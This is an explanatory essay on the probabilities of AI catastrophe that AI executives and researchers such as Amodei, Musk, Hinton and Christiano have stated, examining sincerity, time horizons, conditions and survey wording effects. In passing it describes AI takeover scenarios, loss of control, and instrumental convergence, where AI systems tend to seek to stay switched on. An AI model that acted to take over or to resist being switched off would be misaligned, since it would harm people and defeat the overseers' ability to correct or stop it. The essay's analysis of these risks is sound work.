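# AI Executives' Stated Probabilities of Catastrophe as a Test of Sincerity

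## Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe and the question of sincerity

Several leaders of companies building advanced artificial intelligence have publicly estimated the probability that the technology ends in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go very badly. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has given figures as high as 20%. Other executives decline to give a figure. A person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is usually called p(doom), for "probability of doom". Existential catastrophe here means human extinction or, for some speakers, a permanent loss of comparable size.

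AI executives who warn of catastrophe are still building the technology at great speed. When a chief executive puts the odds of disaster at one in four, a listener may reasonably wonder whether the executive believes it. This is a separate question from whether the estimate is correct.

### A probability for something that has never happened

Most familiar probabilities rest on counting. An insurer knows how often houses burn because many houses have burned. Nobody can count AI catastrophes this way, and humanity has never gone extinct. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that one could get a base rate, though a shaky one, by counting extinctions of other species or past causes of mass death. But a person who gives a p(doom) of 20% usually has neither such a count nor a formal model in mind. The number expresses a credence, which is the degree of belief a person holds, from 0 to 100%,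 whether or not they ever state it.

A credence can still be definite. Suppose two teams that have never met are about to play, and someone thinks team A has a 20% chance of winning. That person should regard 4 to 1 as fair odds: lose $1 if A loses, win $4 if A wins. The expected gain is 0.2 × $4 − 0.8 × $1, which is zero. Someone with a credence of 30% would expect to gain 50 cents from the same bet and should be glad to take it. So the number corresponds to choices a person would make, even with no past matches to consult. (Bets on extinction have an obvious problem with the payout.)

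Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, puts the danger at 10% to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that he has also said anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. The two statements are consistent, since a person can report a gut feeling truthfully or untruthfully. No experiment available today could show that 20% is wrong, but a speaker who says "my figure is 20%" while believing the probability is 2% is making a false statement.

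Credences are also imprecise. AISafety.info notes that people's figures drift with whatever they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new. A listener can therefore infer very little from a difference of a few percentage points between two answers.

### From a forum comment to a public question

The term p(doom) seems to have started on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in AI risk. The suspicion that people inflate their estimates for effect dates from the same time. In May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler asked in a comment there why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". He was writing about the end of the world in general, and one answer he offered was attention-seeking. "Doom sells," he wrote, noting that the astronomer Martin Rees had published a probability of 0.5 in a book and that it had attracted attention.

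For more than a decade, the term p(doom) stayed mostly among forum regulars and AI researchers. It reached a general audience in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton began giving warnings. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was explaining it to readers as new tech slang and mentioned it alongside "rizz". The writer described p(doom) as a score out of 100 and gave a personal score of "maybe 0.05", which could mean 5% or 0.05%.

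The best-known public commitment by AI executives dates from the same year and gives no probability. On 30 May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed it. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentioned that Meta's leaders had not. Altman had criticised an earlier open letter, which asked for a pause in AI development, for lacking technical nuance, and Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more.

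The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short, to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let people who took them seriously see how many others did. But someone who put the probability of extinction from AI at 1% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 60%. A signature shows that an executive was willing to be seen treating extinction as a real possibility, but it gives no probability to compare with what the same executive says three years later.

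A second, much larger wave of attention came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue what people intend), agreed and put his own estimate above 10% within a decade. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026); a similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Many saw Hubinger's reply as a public-relations blunder. Others saw it as calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

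### Exaggeration and reassurance

The exaggeration hypothesis is the suspicion that executives engage in fear marketing, stating a higher probability of catastrophe than they believe because alarm benefits them. Critics differ on how it benefits them.

One version of the doubt about sincerity is that frightening claims serve as advertising. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's training and failures, recounts an alarming episode but omits the human prompts and interventions behind it. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that companies publish these cards voluntarily and suggests that a frightening story brings more publicity than a company could buy. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that she sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). She adds that the claims draw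 attention away from environmental damage and labour exploitation. In the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders reply that they are simply warning people about a future that is coming anyway.

Another version concerns regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives point to enormous future dangers to make present ones look small. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. By September the President of the European Commission was repeating the language of extinction and praising voluntary rules. The timing suggests that the talk was useful to the companies, but it is poor evidence of what anyone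 believed. Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have noticed a narrative that worked than to have met in secret to devise one. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* goes further and allows that large firms may gain from strict oversight without having aimed to.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* links the warnings to fundraising, noting that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026. Its better argument is that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws, research into how models work and progressive taxation, seem too mild for someone who thinks civilisation could be in trouble within a year or two. Yet the same article holds that no company can stop alone, since its staff would leave, its investors would sue and China would carry on. If that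 is right, a terrified executive might well recommend the same mild measures as an indifferent one.

The opposite hypothesis, reassurance, is that executives state a lower probability than they believe to avoid frightening investors and governments. Coxon made this charge in the resignation post, writing that executives and senior researchers choose words for the press that "sound sensible" but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that concern generally rises with seniority. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both, and its writers, who had spent months talking to dozens of company insiders, found them increasingly spooked. These accounts come from people well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check the private conversations they describe.

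In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the marketing explanation by reasoning that if talk of extinction serves the technology industry, the heads of its biggest firms should be spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Lovely found that only one of their leaders, Musk, had stated outright that AI poses an existential risk. The others were generally dismissive. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. But Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 Statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai once named humanity losing control as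 the downside.

Lovely also reports a case of explicit pressure to reassure. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

Critics respond that Nvidia and Apple already had products in high demand, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside money and a reputation for building something momentous, so alarm could help the second pair and inconvenience the first. One reader replied to Lovely that firms with different business models profit from different stories, and that a company that keeps its models closed benefits from the view that open ones are dangerous. Another thought Altman's record looked like that of someone who plays up the danger to win support and drops the subject once it becomes inconvenient. Lovely leaves some room for this,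 writing that if AI companies ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, they no longer do. The survey of big firms is strong evidence against an industry-wide marketing plan, but it can't rule out that a particular executive used alarm as marketing.

The long history of worry about AI catastrophe also doesn't rule out inflated figures, even if the worry is honest. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian members of parliament that the claim that these worries are a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", since they go back decades and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same testimony, on openparliament.ca, Krueger granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

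Some critics don't doubt the executives' honesty. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, blames the laboratories' "ideological commitments" to it. On that view, the problem is that the people in charge believe what they say.

### Sincerity, calibration and consistency

Newport's complaint only makes sense if believing a number and being right about it are different things. Arguments about p(doom) tend to run together three properties of a person's stated probabilities:

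- *Sincerity* is agreement between the probability a person states and the credence they hold.
- *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a calibrated forecaster rates at 10%, about one in ten occurs.
- *Consistency* is agreement among a person's own statements. The same question gets the same answer from one audience to the next, and from one year to the next unless something has happened to change it.

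Each can occur without the others, as some invented executives show.

Anna sincerely reports how likely an AI catastrophe feels to her, but her estimates are unreliable. After a bad night she says 40%, and the following week, with no new evidence, she says 5%. On smaller questions, such as whether a rival will have a security breach this year, events she rates at 40% happen about 10% of the time.

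Ben thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, but he has said 10% in every interview for six years because it sounds responsible. He also says 10% about smaller dangers, and nearly half of them happen. His statements are perfectly consistent with one another, but they are insincere and poorly calibrated.

Suppose Carla employs two forecasting teams that work from different data. Over hundreds of forecasts, events have happened as often as each team predicted. Carla believes neither team, but she reads one team's figures to her board and the other's to regulators, so the board may hear 10% and the regulators 30% on the same question. Her stated probabilities are calibrated because both teams' forecasts are, but they are inconsistent with each other and don't reflect what she believes.

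Checking for contradictions would not show whether Ben is sincere. An honest person with stable views would give a steady number, but that is also the easiest answer for a dishonest person to give. Anna would look far more suspicious than Ben in a collection of press cuttings. Calibration can't be tested either, because that requires many forecasts of events that either happen or don't, and there will never be a list of past human extinctions to check against.

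### Why a number looks like a better test than tone

When executives give no numbers, people judge their sincerity by manner, such as how grave they looked or whether they used the word "extinction". Altman's public remarks show how little this settles. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and expected things to be great. His 2024 essay on the coming age of AI doesn't mention extinction. Lovely, who compiled this sequence, suspects pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but concedes that Altman's views may have changed. Readers can't tell from the remarks which explanation is right, or how large any change was. Someone whose estimate fell from 30% to 25% could have made the same remarks as someone whose estimate fell from 30% to 1%.

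People can use the same word for very different probabilities. AISafety.info notes that "I'm optimistic" can mean a p(doom) below 1% from one speaker and below 20% from another. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her figure, she called herself an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and she said it was more like 15%.

Changes in a stated probability are easier to identify than changes in tone, which are a matter of impression. Anyone can compare the figure an executive gives in March with the one given in October, or a figure given to a Senate committee with one given to shareholders. If an executive moves from 25% to 5%, the change is on the record and somebody can ask for the reason. Under the exaggeration hypothesis, one might expect figures to rise when a company is raising money on its technology's power. Under the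 reassurance hypothesis, one might expect them to fall when nervous investors or regulators are in the room.

Comparing two figures from the same person assumes that the person was answering the same question both times. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several probabilities that the term can refer to, and interviewers rarely say which one they are asking about.

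## What the question asks: the event, the time span and the conditions

Anyone who answers the p(doom) question has to decide which outcomes count as doom, how far ahead to look, and what to assume about the technology and the precautions around it. They also have to decide whether to report their own impression or a figure that takes other people's opinions into account. A different choice on just one of these points can make the answer several times higher or lower, so an executive who gives two very different figures has not necessarily changed their mind or lied.

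### The event

Human extinction is the narrowest common meaning of doom. A permanent loss of control to AI systems is broader, since people could survive it, and "things go badly" can also include wars and dictatorships. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5% to 50% in October 2026 and said the answer depended on the definition of doom.

A commenter in *Taboo p(doom)*, a discussion on LessWrong, imagines two people with the same p(doom). One expects AI to kill everybody for the atoms in their bodies. The other expects humanity to lose influence slowly while nobody dies and perhaps everybody lives very well, and calls this doom because most of the future's potential value is never realised. The two would probably want different laws.

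The most detailed public breakdown comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. In April 2023 he quoted a few numbers on a podcast, saw people misinterpret them, and published a post called *My views on "doom"* to clear up the confusion. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post with charts of his estimates, reproduces the whole list:

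| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| by systems that humans build | 15% |
| by later systems that those AIs build | 7% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| because of a takeover | 11% |
| for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
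| through a takeover | 22% |
| through mass death without a takeover | 9% |
| in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

"Powerful AI" here means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully answer 20%, 22% or 46% when asked for the probability of doom. One reader asked whether the 7% for a takeover by later systems covered only the first ten years after powerful AI. Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish the two. Another reader pointed out that a dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then ended would be neither a good future nor an irreversibly damaged one. Christiano also warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

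On 3 May 2023, six days after the post, The Independent published Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (2023), and Fortune published Bove's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023). Both articles drew on the same podcast interview. Christiano had given roughly even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, and 10% to 20% for a takeover in which many or most people die. The Independent's headline left out the condition about human-level AI, although the article included it. A reader who compared only the headlines might think Christiano had given conflicting estimates of the same event.

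Separate figures for separate events also show disagreements that a single p(doom) hides. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% in 2025 and put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction within 25 years therefore accounts for about three quarters of his p(doom). In Christiano's list, 20 of the 46 points, or 43%, are for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI. Buterin's p(doom) is far lower than Christiano's, but he thinks that doom, if it comes, is much more likely to kill people soon.

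### The time span

A probability without a deadline is hard to compare with anything. The usual way to put two horizons on the same footing is to convert each figure into an annual risk. If the risk is the same every year, call it *h*, then humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h* and through *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of catastrophe within *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, which rearranges to *h* = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/*T*).

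For a 10% risk within ten years, *h* is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. If *h* stays constant for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the total risk over that period is about 54%. An executive who believed this could say "10%" when asked about the next decade and "more likely than not" when asked about the century.

When a probability has no time horizon, as with Amodei's 25%, the annual risk it implies depends on the period assumed. A 25% risk works out to about 2.8% a year over ten years, or about 0.4% a year over 75 years.

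Converting forecasts to annual risk can also reverse their order. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction within three decades, which is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within one decade is at least 1.05% a year. Hubinger's minimum annual risk is therefore higher than Hinton's maximum, even though "more than 10%" looks no worse than "10% to 20%".

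Constant risk is a simplifying assumption, and few people who think about AI catastrophe would forecast it. Many expect the danger to peak around the time AI becomes more capable than people. Someone who expects that to happen by 2030, and thinks humanity will be fairly safe if it survives the next few years, might give almost the same probability of catastrophe by 2036 as by 2100. Someone who thinks today's methods will never produce such AI, but that their successors will and will be hard to control, might give a tiny probability for 2030 and a large one for 2100. Probabilities for two different deadlines help distinguish these views in a way that a single probability can't.

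The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He reasoned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that six months of fully automated research might then bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without better alignment, and thinks most people could die.

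Readers disagreed about how alarmed Christiano sounded in this statement. One joked that he had softened his writing just as AI risk reached the front pages, while another found it stark compared with his earlier work. Christiano also put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would come to only 11.5% after three years. To reach 15%, the risk has to average nearly 6% a year in the second and third years, so Christiano expects it to grow.

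His 2023 list also gives a probability of 15%, for a takeover by systems that humans build. That figure had no calendar deadline, whereas the 2026 figure covers only the period to September 2029, so the matching numbers don't show that his view stayed the same. To work out how far it moved, we would need to know when, in 2023, he expected powerful AI to arrive.

### The conditions

A p(doom) can be an overall probability or a conditional one, which assumes that something else happens first. Most arguments about AI catastrophe assume that somebody builds an AI more capable than people. The overall probability is then roughly the chance that somebody builds it multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose one executive puts these chances at 90% and 10%, and another puts them at 20% and 45%. Both have an overall p(doom) of 9%, but the second thinks such an AI is much less likely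 to be built and much more dangerous if it is.

When the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave 20% in July 2023, he said his inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. If he had been asked only about a world with human-level AI, his figure might have been more than twice as high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026 on the condition that someone creates artificial superintelligence. His 50% is not directly comparable with Bengio's 20%, because Irving assumed that superintelligence would be created, while Bengio allowed for the chance that AI would not reach even human level within a decade.

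Very low figures are also hard to interpret. One LessWrong writer understood Joshua Achiam of OpenAI to put the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone by 2032 at around one in a million, and asked why. Achiam might think such AI won't exist by 2032, or that it will exist but couldn't take over, or that it could take over without killing literally everyone. Someone who gives one in a million for the first reason could still be very worried about 2045.

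Assumptions about precautions change the estimates even more. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build already assumes that people will try to prevent it. When asked what the figure would be if nobody made any effort, he said about 50%, rising to perhaps 80% or 90% if the neglect went on indefinitely. He doubted that this assumption was fully coherent, because it is unclear what counts as "no effort". For example, a company that fixes a dangerous fault because customers complain is already making some effort. Another participant in the same discussion put the risk above 95% if governance was absent or mostly ineffective, and Christiano thought that this difference reflected a real disagreement about how hard the problem is.

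Executives are in an unusual position because they control some of the precautions. The head of a company who says 10% may be assuming that the company will stop training if its tests go badly. If so, the 10% depends partly on a plan the listener hasn't heard. Another executive who had the same fears but didn't plan to stop would honestly give a higher number.

### Private impressions and adjusted figures

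In a question-and-answer session published in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Hinton gave two figures for the existential threat. He said he actually thought it was above 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He offered 10% to 20% as a plausible figure after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

Forecasters distinguish an independent impression, the probability a person reaches from their own reasoning alone, from an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to the judgement of others who have thought about the matter. The difference can be large. If Diana's own reasoning leads her to 60% and four colleagues she respects each say 5%, giving all five opinions equal weight takes her to 16%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

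Which of Hinton's figures is sincere depends on how he responded to the disagreement. If learning that others were less worried lowered his own degree of belief, then he believes 10% to 20%, and the figure above 50% is his estimate before taking their views into account. But he may still believe the higher figure and give the lower one because the higher would sound immodest. His words fit both readings. An executive who privately thinks the probability is 50% and publicly says 15% could give the same explanation, and it might be true.

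Adjusted figures also make agreement look stronger than it is. If ten company leaders each move their estimate towards what the other nine say in public, their estimates will converge even though none of them has new evidence. Anyone who then averages the ten counts the same opinions several times.

The phrase "all things considered" can mean that an estimate allows for efforts at prevention, or that it defers to other people's views. Christiano used the phrase for his 2026 figures. He had used it in the first sense in 2023, when a reader asked whether his numbers allowed for efforts at prevention and he said they did.

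### How much the wording moves answers

The differences described so far came from people who understood the question. Surveys show that answers also change with the wording, in ways that respondents probably don't intend.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. One random group gave the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Another random group gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Since the groups were different, the result doesn't show that any respondent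 was inconsistent. The second group's median may have been higher because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

The next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, about four times as many as the previous one. The medians were again 5% and 10%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. However, the doubling reflects a shift of only about one respondent in ten. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half.

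The median answer stayed at 5% even when the survey asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger lies in this century, or they may pay little attention to deadlines. If they pay little attention to deadlines, converting a stated p(doom) into an annual risk gives it a precision that the speaker never intended. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% a mean, but the mean for the 100-year question was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist could accurately attribute either the median or the mean to "AI researchers".

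Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people, which affect any p(doom) with a deadline. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by certain years. They asked the other half in which years that probability would reach certain levels. Both questions ask for the same forecast, but the first group gave a 50% chance of this happening within 34 years, and the second group within 17. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, had found the same kind of effect in all its prediction questions. The 2023 respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all *tasks* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do all *occupations* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of nearly 70 years. Respondents asked about occupations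 had first considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed their expectations.

The most extreme result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then gave their estimates as "1 in X". The median for AI-caused extinction was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than 2%.

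The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples on the page, so it can't show which was responsible for the difference. Unlikely examples such as lightning may have lowered answers, just as a percentage scale may raise them towards whole numbers. One of the institute's employees, giving a personal opinion, expected a weaker effect among experts who had already thought about the subject. That seems likely, and it should apply to AI executives too, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change a p(doom) by a factor of 600. The experiment is good evidence that a member of the public who says "2%" may have no settled number in mind, but weaker evidence about someone who has discussed the question for ten years.

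Experts also disagree for reasons other than the wording of the question. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. More careful questions would clarify what the two camps disagree about but would not bring them to agreement.

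### The case for dropping p(doom)

King concludes in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the term, which he calls actively harmful. The meanings he lists include AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years, AI doing so within 80 to 200 years, and humanity dying shortly after someone builds human-level AI or superintelligence. The probabilities of these events could differ wildly, as could the reasons for believing them. Two people arguing over a bare "20%" may not know whether they disagree about how fast the technology will advance or about whether anyone can control it.

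A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that the distinctions often matter less than King thinks. In the classic scenario, AI improves itself very quickly and one system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Catastrophe then comes within a few years of human-level AI or not at all, so the probability for those years is close to the probability for all time. The commenter concedes that people now worry about many more kinds of danger. The argument therefore works for an executive who holds the classic view, but a listener would have to ask whether they do.

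Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, also objects to the term p(doom). A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* defended it on practical grounds, arguing that anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover needs at least a rough estimate of its probability. The commenter's own estimates depend on whether AI systems scheme against their developers and whether a responsible company has a three-year lead. But the commenter's biggest complaint about p(doom) is very similar to King's, that it could mean takeover, extinction or several other things.

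King's objection is much weaker against a figure that comes with an event, a deadline and a list of assumptions. An interviewer who hears "20%" can ask for all three in one follow-up question.

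## Executives who have given a number, and how it changed between interviews

Few executives have given a probability of catastrophe more than once. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have the longest records, and people usually quote Amodei at 10% to 25% and Musk at 10% to 20%. Those ranges roughly match what the two men said, but interviewers rarely asked either of them the same question twice. Journalists also tended to report the number without saying what it was a probability of.

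### Dario Amodei

| Date | Occasion and question | Figure | Event, in his words | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference, Utah: is he an optimist or a pessimist about AI? | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | None |
| 6 October 2023 | The Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast: the probability of an AI catastrophe | 10% to 25% | "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None |
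| 17 September 2025 | Axios AI+ DC Summit: what is his p(doom)? | 25% | "things go really, really badly" | None |

*A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that Amodei gave the first figure at the end of a longer discussion of AI's dangers. He had sorted them by how soon they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already here, and within a couple of years people might do serious harm with models good at biology or engineering. Later, AI systems that could act for themselves might become hard to stop, and he put existential risk at the extreme end of that last group. He advised the audience not to "freak out about" it. The interviewer then asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, and he guessed that things would go really well, with a 10% or 20% risk that "this" would go wrong. "This" could mean the loss of control he had just described or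 the whole AI enterprise, but the second reading is more natural because the question was about AI in general.

Three months later, Amodei gave the range that people still quote, 10% to 25%, in an interview with a software investor on The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023). ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, quotes his exact words in *AI Industry Leaders*, its collection of dated quotations. He described the catastrophe more fully than he had before. According to CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, the estimate covered both AI systems going wrong by themselves and people, organisations or states misusing them, for example to start conflicts. He gave the remaining 75% to 90% to a future in which the technology develops smoothly and helps to cure diseases such as cancer.

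At the Axios summit in 2025, the interviewer Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, before giving a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". The figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a mediocre outcome. Either he was sorting every outcome into two groups, or he was speaking loosely.

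Outlets interpreted "really badly" differently. Axios' *Amodei on AI* defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the event a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks, which had both come up in the same conversation.

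If Windows Central understood him correctly, his 25% covered more outcomes than it had in 2023. Suppose 8 of the 25 points were for an unemployment crisis. That would leave only 17 for the disasters he had described two years earlier, so he would have become less worried about those even though his overall number stayed the same.

Amodei's 25% estimate probably covered about the same event as his 2023 one, although only he could confirm this. The evidence that he had broadened it is thin. The 2023 estimate already included misuse by states, so security failures were not a new addition. In May 2025 he had warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. If he thought this fairly likely and counted it as things going really badly, he could hardly have kept his total down to 25%. At the summit he suggested retraining,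 government support and perhaps a tax on AI companies, which sound like ways to get people through a painful period in a future that otherwise goes well. When he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, he described the same two main risks as in 2023, misuse and loss of control.

How much his estimate changed depends on whether one compares the midpoints or the upper ends of his three answers. The midpoints are 15%, 17.5% and 25%, a rise of two thirds in just over two years. The upper ends are 20%, 25% and 25%, with no change after October 2023. Axios used the upper end when it wrote in 2025 that he had given 25% in the past, which is true only of the top of his range. VandeHei could have cleared this up by asking whether he had dropped the lower end of 10%.

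Amodei's warnings grew stronger in 2026, but they are harder to compare with his earlier answers. In January he published a long essay on AI risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. Someone could accept that conditional claim and still think wise intervention very likely. Amodei also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but a danger can get closer without becoming more probable. Someone who expected in 2023 that the critical period would begin around 2028 would be three years closer to it in 2026, even if their p(doom) had not changed.

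Amodei also said that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted this disclaimer in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, was more troubled by the essay's ending, where he thought Amodei committed himself to the race for superintelligence and ruled out doing much about it. That may be a reason to doubt Amodei's judgement, but the essay gives no new figure to compare with his earlier ones. In September 2026, Axios cited his 25% figure from the year before, and in another article the same week it gave 10% to 25%.

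### Elon Musk

| Date | Occasion and question | Figure | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Closed Senate forum on AI | Reportedly "above zero" | AI destroys civilisation | None |
| March 2024 | Remarks covered by Business Insider | 10% to 20% | AI destroys humanity | None |
| October 2024 | Conference in Riyadh | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| February 2025 | Public remarks | 20% | "annihilation" | None |
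| March 2025 | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz: how real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity? | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | As in the question | 5 to 10 years |
| 2025 | X Takeover event | 10% | A future "like Terminator" | None |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist: has he changed his view since giving 10% to 20% for killer robots? | "It's not zero" | "risk associated with AI and robots" | None |

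Between March 2024 and the end of 2025, every figure Musk gave for the chance of catastrophe was between 10% and 20%. Sometimes he gave the chance of a good outcome instead. PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* records that at the X Takeover event he rated the future 80%, "maybe 90%", likely to be "awesome". In February 2025 he called a good outcome 80% likely and spoke of "only" a 20% chance of annihilation. None of this suggests that his estimate changed. He gives a rough range, and on a given day he may mention only one end of it.

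Musk's estimate has stayed at 10% to 20%, but he has described the event differently. AI could "go bad" without annihilating anybody, and people could survive a war with robots, as some do in the *Terminator* films. If Musk had these differences in mind, it would be surprising for his estimate to stay the same, since the broader events ought to be more probable. More likely he has one general idea of AI turning out terribly and describes it in whatever words suit the occasion.

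Cruz was the only interviewer who got a deadline from Musk, and he got it simply by asking. Reilly, writing in The Spectator that week, counted the answer among Musk's "absolutely terrifying prognostications". Even with the deadline, the answer covers a wide range of beliefs, from a 10% risk over ten years, which is about 1% a year if the risk is constant, to a 20% risk over five years, which is about 4.4% a year. Musk could have moved from one to the other without contradicting his answer to Cruz.

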